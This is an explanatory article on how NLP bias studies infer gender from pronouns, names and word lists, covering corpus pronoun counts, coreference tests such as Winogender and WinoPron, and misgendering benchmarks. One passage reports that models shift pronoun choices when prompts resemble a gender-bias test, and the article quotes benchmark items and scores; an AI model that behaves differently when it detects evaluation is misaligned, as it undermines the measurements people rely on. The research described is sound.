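# Gender proxies in NLP bias research: pronouns, first names, word lists and word pairs

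## What gender means in a bias study, and what a proxy is

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, from machine translation and search to chatbots. Researchers in the field have long asked whether such systems portray or treat people differently according to gender. In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) report that the first paper in the field's main archive on detecting gender bias dates from 2004. They had collected 304 papers on the subject by June 2021. Gender is still the form of social bias that NLP researchers study most. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias from ten years of leading conferences and found that 151 dealt with gender.

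Very few of these studies observe anyone's gender. A researcher with a million news articles has only the text, and so infers gender from a feature such as a pronoun, a first name or a noun like "mother". Such a feature is a gender proxy. A study's findings depend on the proxy it uses and on what the researchers mean by "gender", since the word has several senses that can classify the same person differently.

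### Five senses of gender

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) takes most of the distinctions below from linguistics and sociology. The paper is about coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Confusing the senses of gender leads directly to errors in this task.

Social gender is the gender a person identifies with and lives as. Only that person can report it with authority, and most texts contain no such report. Cao and Daumé also use the term for the roles and traits that a society expects of men and women. In their usage, someone who hears "My cousin is a librarian" and pictures a woman is responding to social gender. It is clearer to call the gender they picture perceived gender, meaning the gender that a reader, a listener or a model attributes to someone from cues. Besides words, people use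 voice, face and movement as cues, according to research reviewed in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026).

The other senses of gender are linguistic. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", "king" or "Mrs.", whether or not the word refers to anyone. Some words are hard to classify. "Actress" is feminine by definition, but "actor" is masculine for some English speakers and neutral for others. Referential gender appears only when someone refers to a particular person in a way that marks gender. English speakers do this mainly with the third-person pronouns "he", "she", singular "they" and neopronouns (newer forms such as "xe"). In Cao and Daumé's example "Every son loves his parents", the word "his" agrees with the lexical gender of "son" but refers to no particular son, so a program that counts it as one man is miscounting.

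Finally, grammatical gender is a class of nouns that other words must agree with. French has two such classes, which include nouns for objects such as tables and chairs as well as nouns for people. English is usually analysed as having none.

These senses often match, so they are easy to confuse, but none of them has to match another. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it, so their referential gender changes with the setting while their social gender may stay the same. Much of NLP has instead used what Cao and Daumé call the "folk" model, in which there are two genders, fixed at birth, that always match linguistic forms. They coded about 150 NLP papers that mention gender. Of the 27 that dealt with both linguistic and social gender, three distinguished the two.

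A bias study may concern the gender of the people a text mentions or of the person who wrote it. Evidence about one is usually no evidence about the other. For example, frequent use of "she" in a biography doesn't indicate the biographer's gender. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, found that researchers who wanted to know authors' gender mostly guessed it from first names or profile photos. They argue that the author's own answer should be the standard where it is possible to ask. Chatbots add a complication, since the user who writes a request may be asking on behalf of somebody else.

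### Proxies as measurements

Social scientists call something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology, a construct, and they call turning it into something countable operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to the study of fairness in computing. One of their simplest examples is socioeconomic status, which cannot be measured directly, so a researcher may use income as a proxy. If *s* is status, *i* is income and *î* is income as recorded, the simplest way to use the proxy is to assume that *s* = *i* and *î* = *i*, and therefore that *s* = *î*.

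Either assumption can fail. The first fails if, for example, a retired landowner has high standing but little income. Jacobs and Wallach describe a failure of the second, in which a British benefits system could mistake two monthly wages for one month's income because both arrived within the same assessment period.

A gender proxy relies on the same two steps. Anyone who counts "she" as a woman assumes that the pronoun shows the person's gender and that the software has linked the pronoun to the right person. Better software can make the second assumption more reliable, but not the first.

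Random errors tend to cancel in a large sample, but errors that differ systematically between groups do not. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating sites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging does not recover the true difference. First names have a similar weakness. Gautam (2026) points out in *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* that many Chinese names carry no gender association when written in the Latin alphabet. A name-based count will therefore drop or mislabel some populations much more than others.

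Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures the concept it stands for, and it depends on what the proxy is used for. Gautam separates identity, socialisation, expression and perception, any of which a study might measure. A name is weak evidence of how a person identifies, but it can be decent evidence of how strangers will see that person. So a list of typical women's names may work poorly in a study of who writes research papers but quite well in a study of how a hiring tool treats applicants.

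The hiring study *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) operationalises one construct, an applicant's gender as the model perceives it, in two ways. One experiment signals gender with the 25 top male and 25 top female names from the US Census Bureau, on the assumption that a model has seen these names often and associates them with a gender. The other adds "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them" after each of the 25 most gender-neutral names.

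If the two experiments gave the same result, that would be evidence of convergent validity, which means that different indicators of the same concept agree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists convergent validity as a component of construct validity, along with discriminant validity, which fails when a measure also picks up another construct. First names carry this risk because they can suggest a person's generation, race and religion as well as gender.

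Agreement between two proxies doesn't show that either is accurate, because both may leave out the same people. A name list and a pronoun count that recognise only women and men, for example, will both leave everyone else out. Two proxies can also disagree when both are accurate, since one may track how people identify and the other how readers see them. Jacobs and Wallach think something similar happens in disputes over definitions of fairness, where people who seem to be arguing about formulas actually disagree about what fairness is. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) looked at bias measures in general in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*. For some measures then in use, they found little or no evidence of correlation with other bias measures or with harm in actual applications.

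### How often researchers used each proxy

Devinney and colleagues made the fullest count of proxies, reading 176 papers on gender bias. They first read 126 papers gathered in the summer of 2020, then a random sample of 50 published in 2020 and 2021.

| Proxy | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 34 (27%) | 18 (36%) |
| Word lists | 31 (25%) | 15 (30%) |
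| Word pairs | 26 (21%) | 9 (18%) |
| First names | 21 (17%) | 8 (16%) |
| Gender labels from annotators or datasets | 12 (10%) | 6 (12%) |
| Grammatical gender | 6 (5%) | 4 (8%) |

A paper could use several of these proxies or none, so the columns do not add up to the totals. A word list here is an unordered set of gendered terms, and a word pair matches two terms as equivalent except for gender, such as "king" and "queen". With only 50 papers in the second round, the apparent rise in pronoun use could easily be due to chance.

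In the same survey, 93.6% of the first-round papers and 82% of the second-round papers considered only women and men. (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, give "over 93%" for the whole set, but the share across all 176 papers is 90%.) About half of the papers in each round, 62 of 126 and 24 of 50, never explained what they meant by gender, so readers had to infer it from the method. In another seven papers in the first round and two in the second, readers could not infer it even from the method.

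These figures describe research from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly on kinds of system that have since lost ground to large language models. Ghosh and Wilson collected papers in January 2025 and found that 138 of the 151 that dealt with gender (91%) still treated it as binary. Researchers do seem more willing to admit this now. Of those 138 papers, 114 named the binary treatment as a limitation, often explaining that existing datasets have only two labels. In Devinney and colleagues' survey, about a fifth of first-round papers and a third of second-round papers acknowledged that gender is not binary but did not act on it.

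The comparison is loose, because Ghosh and Wilson's ten years overlap with the period of the earlier survey, and the 91% does not measure recent practice on its own. Ghosh and Wilson also did not count proxies. Findings for speech technology are similar. *Beyond the binary* (2024) covers 107 papers from ten years. Of these papers, 73.8% do not define gender, 86% treat it as binary and 82% do not use or define the term "perceived gender". Definitions became more common from 2023, though most papers that year still had none.

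### The systems under test and the kinds of bias

Most of the studies examine either word embeddings or language models. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these lists from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Arithmetic on the lists can then reflect some relations between word meanings. For example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

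A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to assign probabilities to sequences of words. Many current models do this by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, and they write by choosing one token after another. Chatbots are language models trained further to follow instructions. A researcher can test a model by examining the probabilities it assigns, for instance to "he" and "she" after "The nurse said that", or by having it write and examining the text.

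*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP and found that they used "bias" for a wide range of system behaviours, often without explaining who is harmed or how. It sorted the papers by two broad types of harm. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, such as jobs or credit. Representational harm is the demeaning or unfavourable portrayal of a group, or the failure to recognise that it exists. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

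A stereotyped association is a link in a model between a gender and a trait, role or occupation, as when the embedding for "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". The association is a property of the model, and finding one does not show that it affects anyone.

Under-representation means that a gender appears in data or output at a lower rate than a stated standard. Whether a gender counts as under-represented can therefore depend on the standard chosen. If women make up 30% of the engineers in a model's stories, they are under-represented relative to the general population but over-represented relative to an engineering workforce that is 20% women.

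Unequal performance means that a system makes more errors for one gender than for another. Comparing accuracy for women and men was the most common way to measure bias in both rounds of Devinney and colleagues' survey (51 and 21 papers). Unequal treatment means that a system gives different advice, scores or decisions when only the gender cue differs. There may be no correct answer to check against, so the evidence is the difference itself, and that evidence is sound only if nothing but the cue changed.

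Misgendering is referring to someone with words that do not match their gender. Pronouns are the familiar case, but *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) also counts nouns and inflections, as well as neutral wording for a person when the system has been told their gendered pronouns. *ProText* (2026) discusses misgendering alongside "gendering", which means assuming someone's gender when the context gives no indication of it. To test for misgendering, researchers need to know or stipulate how the person identifies rather than rely on perceived gender.

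Erasure means that a system or a study does not represent a group at all. Cao and Daumé imagine a search engine that ranks pages by how often they mention a person. If its software cannot connect the pronoun "xyr" to anyone, pages about a person who uses it will be missing from the results. Hafner and colleagues looked for erasure in 16 language models with sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is …". They compared the probability of continuations like "nonbinary" and "genderqueer" with that of 47 random nouns for non-human things. Some models consistently gave the random nouns the higher probability. A study that uses a proxy with only two values also erases other genders, regardless of which model it tests.

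### One passage, four readings

Here are two invented sentences: "Alex Chen, a single mother and surgeon, finished her shift. The nurse said he would call Jordan's wife." They mention four people: Alex, the nurse, Jordan and Jordan's wife.

The passage has one feminine pronoun ("her") and one masculine pronoun ("he"), so a pronoun count is balanced. Matching the pronouns to the occupations, with "he" naturally read as the nurse, gives a female surgeon and a male nurse, which goes against stereotype.

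A list of gendered nouns matches "mother" and "wife", so the score is two feminine and none masculine. The list does not count the nurse, and it gives a woman mentioned only in passing as much weight as the main character. Many lists mix nouns with pronouns. Van der Wal and colleagues give "man, he, boy" against "woman, she, girl" as typical, and a longer list of that sort would change the score to three feminine and one masculine.

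The first name "Alex" has no unique gender association in the United States and Canada, as Gautam notes, and parents give "Jordan" to both girls and boys. A study that keeps only clearly gendered names would therefore discard the passage. A tool that assigns whichever gender is more common among people with the name might well label Alex a man in the same sentence that contains "mother" and "her".

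A researcher who wants to test a model for unequal treatment could instead swap every gendered word for its partner: "Alex Chen, a single father and surgeon, finished his shift. The nurse said she would call Jordan's husband." The swap turns a female surgeon and a male nurse into a male surgeon and a female nurse, which also makes both people match the stereotypes for their jobs. If a model handles the new version better, the cause could be the gender of either person or the fit between gender and job. Many readers will also take Jordan for a man in the original and a woman in the swapped version, although neither version has a gendered word that refers to Jordan.

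## Counting pronouns in corpora and model output

Third-person pronouns are very frequent in English, so counting them is an easy way to look for under-representation. *ROBBIE* (2023), a comparison of bias tests for language models, described pronoun frequency as "quickly becoming a standard proxy metric for gender bias".

### From a word list to a verdict

A researcher first chooses which forms to count. *ROBBIE* counts "she, her, hers, herself" and "he, him, his, himself", along with seven forms of "they". None of these lists includes neopronouns, so the count misses anyone who uses them.

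Pronouns can be counted by token or by document. A token count includes every occurrence of a form, while a document count is the number of documents that contain at least one form from the list. The usual summary is the she-share, *S* / (*S* + *H*), where *S* is the number of she-forms (or documents containing them) and *H* is the same number for he-forms.

Counting pronouns and counting documents can give opposite results. In an invented corpus of ten documents, one is a long profile of a woman with 60 she-forms, two are short reports with five she-forms each, six have five he-forms each, and the last has neither. She-forms make up 70 of the 100 pronouns, a share of 70%, but they appear in only three of the nine documents that have either form, a share of 33%. Both figures are correct, but the pronoun share depends heavily on the one long profile.

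The she-share must then be compared with a standard, and the choice of standard can change the result, as with the engineers in the earlier example. Published studies of generated stories use different standards. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) uses parity within each occupation, so an occupation passes if a model writes 12 stories about women and 12 about men. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, instead compare each occupation with US labour statistics. A model that made half its carpenters women would meet the parity standard but differ widely from the labour statistics. Gadhia and colleagues treat the statistics as a reference point, not as a target that models should match.

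### Pronoun counts of training data

In an early count by a model developer, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 75% of the documents in the models' English training data contain a gender pronoun, a category that includes "they". Of those documents, 28% contain a she-form and 51% a he-form. *BeanCounter* (2024), which describes a dataset of business filings, reports its figures in the same way. *ROBBIE* divides by all documents, so its percentages are not directly comparable. The table gives every percentage as a share of all documents. For Llama 2 and BeanCounter, this is the published figure multiplied by the share of documents with any gender pronoun. The figures for PaLM, an earlier Google model, are taken from *ROBBIE*, which quotes them.

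| Text | She-forms | He-forms | They-forms | Ratio of he to she |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 26.6% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 1.80 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 23.6% | 52.5% | 65.2% | 2.22 |
| English Wikipedia | 14.4% | 39.5% | 33.9% | 2.75 |
| Hacker News (technology forum) | 7.2% | 27.3% | 59.9% | 3.78 |
| PaLM training data | 14% | 30% | 41% | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 training data | 21.4% | 38.2% | 65.0% | 1.78 |
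| BeanCounter (business filings) | 20.3% | 33.1% | 64.0% | 1.63 |

He-forms appear in more documents than she-forms in all seven collections. But in the Llama 2 data, "female" appears in more documents than "male". *Llama 2* suggests that this may reflect linguistic markedness, writers' tendency to mention gender when it departs from an assumed default, as in "female engineer".

*Llama 2* also suggests that a model trained on such data may produce "he" more often than "she", but does not test this. Gadhia and colleagues came closer to testing it with OLMo 3, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The examples used to teach it to follow instructions contain 2.41 million feminine words and 2.24 million masculine ones, counting pronouns, nouns and titles, which is a feminine surplus of 7.7%. When asked for stories about workers of unstated gender, the model trained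 on these examples had 2.31 times the base model's odds of writing about a woman rather than a man. The surplus is too small to explain this change, and most mentions of occupations in the same data are masculine. So an overall count of gendered words can be a poor guide to what a model will write.

Newer disclosures are not always more informative. For its Nemotron-3.5-Lightning model, NVIDIA reports that about 12% of samples mention gender explicitly and that male-only references "significantly outnumber" female-only ones, but it gives no ratio or separate count of pronouns. NVIDIA also says that much of the training data came from other language models, so the pronouns that models write can end up in later training data.

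### Pronouns in generated stories

Researchers who count pronouns in model output usually leave a character's gender unstated and collect many continuations. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a short story about a talking animal, such as a bear that says it must go to the river. They varied the animal, the setting and the randomness of the output, and collected 23,800 stories. They used coreference software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal, because a simple word search would also have counted those for other characters. On 200 stories they labelled by hand, the software scored 0.95, where 1 means no missed or false matches.

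Their standard was human writing from an earlier survey, in which 1,327 people had continued almost the same story. The last column below is the she-share, calculated from the other figures.

| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun | She-share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 10% |
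| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 1% |

OLMo 3's she-share is close to that of the human respondents, but only 3.2% of its stories have a feminine main character, about a quarter of the human figure. The she-share doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out the 85% of stories with no gendered pronoun for the animal.

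Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording can contribute to erasure, because feminine characters almost disappear while masculine ones remain. They suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias are the cause, but did not test this. "It" is also an ordinary pronoun for an animal, and people avoided gendered pronouns in nearly half of their stories. The models were one-sixth as likely as people to write a feminine character, but people saw only the river setting. In the models' river stories, the feminine rate was 2.8%, about one-fifth of the rate in people's stories. The respondents were also readers of one data-journalism outlet, not a sample of the public.

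### Prompts that signal a gender test

A model's choice of pronoun also depends on how the prompt presents the task. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models sentences such as "There is a person with long hair" and measured how likely each model was to refer to the person as "he", "she" or "they". Some prompts added an instruction to complete the description. Others mentioned gender, for example by asking the model to infer the person's gender.

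Gao and Kreiss measured the difference between two versions of a prompt as

APD = ½ Σ |*P*₁(*g*) − *P*₂(*g*)|,

where *g* runs over "he", "she" and "they", and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of each pronoun under the two versions. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Most models averaged about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction.

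Models consistently shifted towards "they" and away from "he" when prompts looked more like a gender test, while the effect on "she" varied by model. Gao and Kreiss think models may have learned how text about gender bias is usually written, but they do not conclude that the models are aware of being tested.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a he/she ratio. Suppose a plain prompt gives 60% "he", 30% "she" and 10% "they", and a prompt that mentions gender gives 20%, 20% and 60%. The APD is 0.5. The she-share rises from 33% to 50%, which looks like a move to parity, even though "she" has become less common. If "they" had instead replaced "he" and "she" in proportion, the she-share would have stayed at 33% despite a large change in the output. It is safer to report all three pronouns separately, along with the share of outputs that have none, since some models in the experiment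 avoided pronouns by writing "this person" or "the individual".

A continuation that begins with "they" might still state a gender later, as in "They are a woman". Gao and Kreiss searched these continuations for 18 words, including "woman", "male" and "husband", and found that about 1.5% later stated a gender. The rate was 0.95% when the prompt mentioned gender and 2.05% when it did not. This is good evidence that continuations beginning with "they" rarely went on to specify a gender, although outputs were at most 50 tokens long and the search did not cover names or later pronouns.

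The size of the shift is less certain because the multiple-choice task, one of the four, changed the answer options as well as the framing. In the prompts printed in the paper, "She" is an option only when the prompt doesn't mention gender, and "They" only when it does. That difference alone could move answers towards "they". The free-completion task does not have this problem.

### What a pronoun count misses

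A masculine generic is a masculine word used for people of any gender, as in "a driver must carry his licence" or "man is mortal". Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023), in *Transcending the "Male Code"*, explain that speakers often treat such words as neutral even though their form is masculine. A pronoun count cannot distinguish generic pronouns from those that refer to men, so it counts the driver as a man. This is an error if the aim is to count the men in a text, but the pronoun may still be relevant to a measure of perceived gender, because readers may picture a man.

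"They" has a similar problem, because the lists above match it whether it refers to one person, a group or objects. *Llama 2* labels "they" and its forms "unspecified" and *BeanCounter* labels them "unknown", but a high rate of "they" does not show that a text mentions many people of unspecified gender, let alone non-binary people.

Many mentions of people contain no pronoun, so a pronoun count misses sentences like "The minister resigned." In *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025), software linked each mention of a person in a news corpus to that person, and each person to a set of pronouns. Only 36% of the 91,639 mentions were pronouns. Repeated mentions also affect counts. People with she/her pronouns were 43% of the people in the corpus but received 39% of the mentions, because the average person with he/him pronouns was mentioned more often.

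Pronoun counts can also miss characters' gender in first- and second-person text, since "I" and "you" do not mark gender in English. Of Gadhia and colleagues' stories about characters of stated gender, 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. They therefore had another language model label the character's gender in each story, and its labels matched the stated gender 90.5% of the time. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) uses characters' names instead of pronouns for the same reason, and because it is hard to tell which character a pronoun refers to. Counting pronouns also does not test whether a system handles a given pronoun correctly, which is one of the things the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) aims to test.

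### Can nearby words show how people are portrayed?

A pronoun count can reveal under-representation but not how a text portrays people. A corpus with equal numbers of "she" and "he" could still present every woman as somebody's wife. One way to address this is to also count the words near each pronoun.

Raw counts of nearby words are misleading when one pronoun is more common. Researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula as

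PMI(pronoun, word) = log [ *P*(pronoun, word) / (*P*(pronoun) × *P*(word)) ].

Suppose that, of 1,000 sentences, 600 contain "he", 200 contain "she" and 40 contain "gentle". "Gentle" appears with "he" in 18 sentences and with "she" in 12. If the words occurred independently, the expected counts would be 24 and 8. The PMI of "gentle" is therefore negative with "he" and positive with "she", even though "gentle" appears more often with "he".

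Word embeddings also reflect nearby words, which adds information that frequency lacks. The supplement to *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* found no evidence that its lists of words for women and for men differed in typical frequency. In the embeddings, however, words for women were closer to stereotypically feminine traits than to stereotypically masculine ones, while words for men were about equally close to both. General words for people, such as "person" and "someone", were also closer to words for men than to words for women. Removing "he", "man" and related forms, along with their feminine counterparts, reduced that difference only from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, so masculine generics do not explain it.

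Generic uses of "he" can distort results for individual pronouns. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025), which analyses older web pages and Twitter posts, found that vague phrases such as "do so" had a strong masculine association. It attributes this to the use of "he" for people in general. A word near a pronoun may not describe the person the pronoun refers to. In "He called her hysterical", the word "hysterical" is near both pronouns, but it describes the woman and expresses the man's opinion. Counting pronouns also misses people who are mentioned without one.

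Nearby words can reveal a stereotyped association across a corpus, but they are weak evidence of how it portrays particular people. Measuring that requires software to work out who does what in each sentence. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* did this and counted how often each person was the grammatical subject. Its figures average about 2.7 times per person with she/her pronouns and 3.3 times per person with he/him pronouns.

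## Changing the pronoun in coreference and completion tests

Researchers test whether a pronoun changes how well a system works by writing a sentence, replacing only the pronoun and comparing the results.

### Winogender, WinoBias and GAP

Two datasets from 2018 made this design popular. Rachel Rudinger and colleagues wrote one of them, Winogender Schemas, to test coreference resolution. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WINOPRON*, illustrate it with a cashier and a customer:

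- The cashier told the customer that his card was declined.
- The cashier told the customer that his shift ended soon.

The card belongs to the customer and the shift to the cashier, whether the pronoun is "his", "her" or "their". Suppose a system links "his shift" to the cashier but "her shift" to the customer. Only the pronoun has changed, so researchers interpret the different answer as bias. The system appears to associate cashiers with "his" more than with "her".

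Winogender pairs 60 occupations with another participant, such as a customer or a patient. Each pair has two sentence templates, each with a "he", "she" and "they" version, for a total of 360 sentences. Rudinger and colleagues compared systems' errors on masculine and feminine pronouns with US employment statistics. WinoBias, also from 2018, has similar sentences about occupations but uses only "he" and "she". Both datasets can reveal unequal performance and stereotyped associations between pronouns and occupations.

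The sentences are invented, however, and few people write like that. GAP, also from 2018, uses Wikipedia passages in which it is hard to tell which named person "he" or "she" refers to. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) quotes a passage that names Florence White and Lady Arundel and then mentions "her 1932 English Cookery book". If "her" were changed to "his", it would refer to neither woman. Researchers therefore can't swap pronouns in GAP as they do in Winogender. They can only compare accuracy on passages with "she" and passages with "he", which also differ in subject, length and difficulty. GAP is more realistic than Winogender, but a difference in accuracy is weaker evidence that the pronoun has an effect.

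### Faults in the templates

Winogender treats "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues found that 89 of its 120 templates use the nominative ("he"), 27 the possessive ("his") and only four the accusative ("him").

They also found templates that broke the dataset's own rules. The two sentences of a pair should be identical up to the pronoun, so that only the ending gives the answer. In one pair, though, each sentence begins with the person its pronoun refers to, the counsellor in one and the patient in the other, so a program that always picks the first person mentioned would get both right. Another 17% of the templates needed rewording for singular "they" because of verbs such as "was".

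The corrected dataset, WinoPron, has 120 templates for each of the three forms and adds the neopronoun "xe", for a total of 1,440 sentences. Singular "they" caused the most trouble in writing the dataset. If an advisor and a student discuss "their future", the future could belong to either of them or to both.

All nine systems that Gautam and colleagues tested did worse on WinoPron than on Winogender. Their F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed and false links, fell by 10 points on average and in one case from 85.5 to 64.4. The two datasets differ in several ways, so the drop has no single cause, but accusative pronouns probably contributed to it. Every system had the most difficulty with that form. FLAN-T5-xxl, the largest language model in the test, was right on 96.3% of nominative sentences, 90.0% of possessive ones and 78.6% of accusative ones. Winogender has only four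 accusative templates, so it could hardly have shown this pattern.

Average accuracy also made the systems look more dependable than they were. The best system solved both sentences of a pair only 51.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A system that always links "her" to the customer gets half of the cashier sentences right without using their endings.

### Separating bias from inability

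A wrong answer may simply mean that a system is bad at the task, so Gautam and colleagues look for bias only where they have evidence that the system can do it.

They start with the template pairs for which the system names one of the two people, rightly or wrongly, and keep those it solves with at least one pronoun. If it gets both cashier sentences right with "his", for example, it can evidently tell that the shift is the cashier's and the card is the customer's. They then check the same pair with the other pronouns. If the system chooses the cashier in both sentences when the pronoun is "her", it has a positive bias between "her" and "cashier". If it chooses the customer both times, the bias is negative. The score is the percentage of the remaining cases that show either bias.

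Gautam and colleagues applied the method to two sizes of SpanBERT, a language model with extra training in coreference. The smaller one was biased in a larger share of cases. Both had more negative than positive biases.

The biases also differed between forms of the same pronoun. To compare two forms, Gautam and colleagues divided the number of occupations with a bias for both by the number with a bias for either, so that 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical lists. For "him" and "his" the result was 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.22 in the larger. The smaller model had a positive bias between "manager" and "them" and a negative one between "manager" and "their". Some results fit familiar stereotypes, such as the larger model's negative bias between "secretary" and all three masculine forms.

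So a bias score for "he" is a poor predictor of the score for "him" or "his". It is less clear that grammar is the reason, because each occupation has only one pair of templates per form. Changing "him" to "his" therefore also changes the rest of the sentence, and that wording could account for the difference. For the same reason, a model that shows no bias on these sentences may still show it on others. Rudinger and colleagues had already warned that their schemas can provide evidence of bias but cannot prove its absence.

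### Pronouns and social gender

When researchers compare pronoun errors with the number of women in an occupation, they assume that an error on "her" is an error about women. Cao and Daumé object to this assumption because referential gender need not match social gender. For example, some women go by "they".

Gautam and colleagues accept the objection. They call what they measure "pronominal bias" and advise other researchers to justify any inference from a pronoun to social gender. In these terms, the cashier test shows that a system handles "her" worse than "his" in certain sentences. Whether it serves women worse depends on whom those pronouns refer to in the texts it will process.

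The objection limits what researchers can conclude from a pronoun test, but pronouns are still a reasonable choice for English. People can say which pronouns they use, so researchers have something definite to check. A pronoun also fits almost any sentence and, unlike a first name, suggests nothing about a person's religion or generation.

These advantages shrink if a test has only "he" and "she", as most of the studies in Devinney and colleagues' survey did. The Gender Census is a yearly survey of people whose gender is not simply male or female. In 2023, more than 75% of its respondents chose "they", and "xe" was the most popular neopronoun, according to *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024). A two-pronoun test can also make a system look better than it is. LingMess, a specialised coreference program, did well on WinoPron's "he" and "she" sentences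 but was close to chance on "they" and near zero on "xe".

### Models that are told which pronouns to use

Misgendering tests measure whether a model uses the right pronoun for a person, which is a separate skill from working out whom a pronoun refers to. They avoid part of Cao and Daumé's objection because the text has already given the correct pronoun, so researchers need not infer anyone's gender.

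Each item in MISGENDERED, a 2023 dataset, states a person's pronouns and then leaves a blank for one of them. One item gives Aamari's pronouns as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and continues: "Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." The items cover all five grammatical forms. Language models of the time filled about 76% of the blanks correctly for "he" and "she", about a third for "they" and about 8% for neopronouns.

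Those scores are now out of date. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in July 2025 with five newer models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, the prompt also contained solved examples.

| Model | "he" | "she" | "they" | "xe" | All pronouns | All pronouns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
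| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 | 66.9 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 | 27.8 | 88.5 |

For the two best models, the earlier disadvantage of neopronouns had disappeared. Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on "he" and "vi" and made no errors on "xe". Developers have since released several newer generations of these models, so even the 2025 scores are out of date.

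A low score can reflect inability rather than bias. DeepSeek-V3 scored 28%, probably because it had trouble with the format of the question. It did worse on "she" than on "xe", and a few examples raised its score to 88.5%. Grammar also affected accuracy. Qwen-Turbo filled 91% of nominative blanks correctly but only 34% of those that needed a form like "hers".

Tang and colleagues added a second task that, unlike the blank-filling test, assumes a person's pronoun reveals their gender. The model reads "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and must say whether Alex is male, female or non-binary. Only "non-binary" counts as correct for a neopronoun, and only "male" for "he". With feminine names and "he", Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer 41.7% of the time, which Tang and colleagues interpret as bias from the name. It may well be, but a person called Abigail who goes by "he"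 is not necessarily a man, so the answers marked wrong are not clearly wrong.

### Adding another person

Each prompt in MISGENDERED mentions only one person, so a model can succeed by copying the only pronouns it contains. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues made this harder with RUFF, a dataset of over five million short narratives that can include a second person. One narrative begins by saying that an accountant's stomach is full after her big meal. The model must then fill the blank in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns" with "his", "her", "their" or "xyr". Up to five sentences about somebody else, such as a taxpayer who needs coffee because their day began early, may separate the two sentences about the accountant.

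People find this task easy. Two people filled in 600 items, and each got 99.8% right. Gautam and colleagues also tested 37 versions of language models, none newer than 2023. Most did well when the text mentioned only the accountant, though they did better with "he" than with "she", and better with "she" than with "they" or "xe". Adding one sentence about the taxpayer reduced accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five such sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right 37% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

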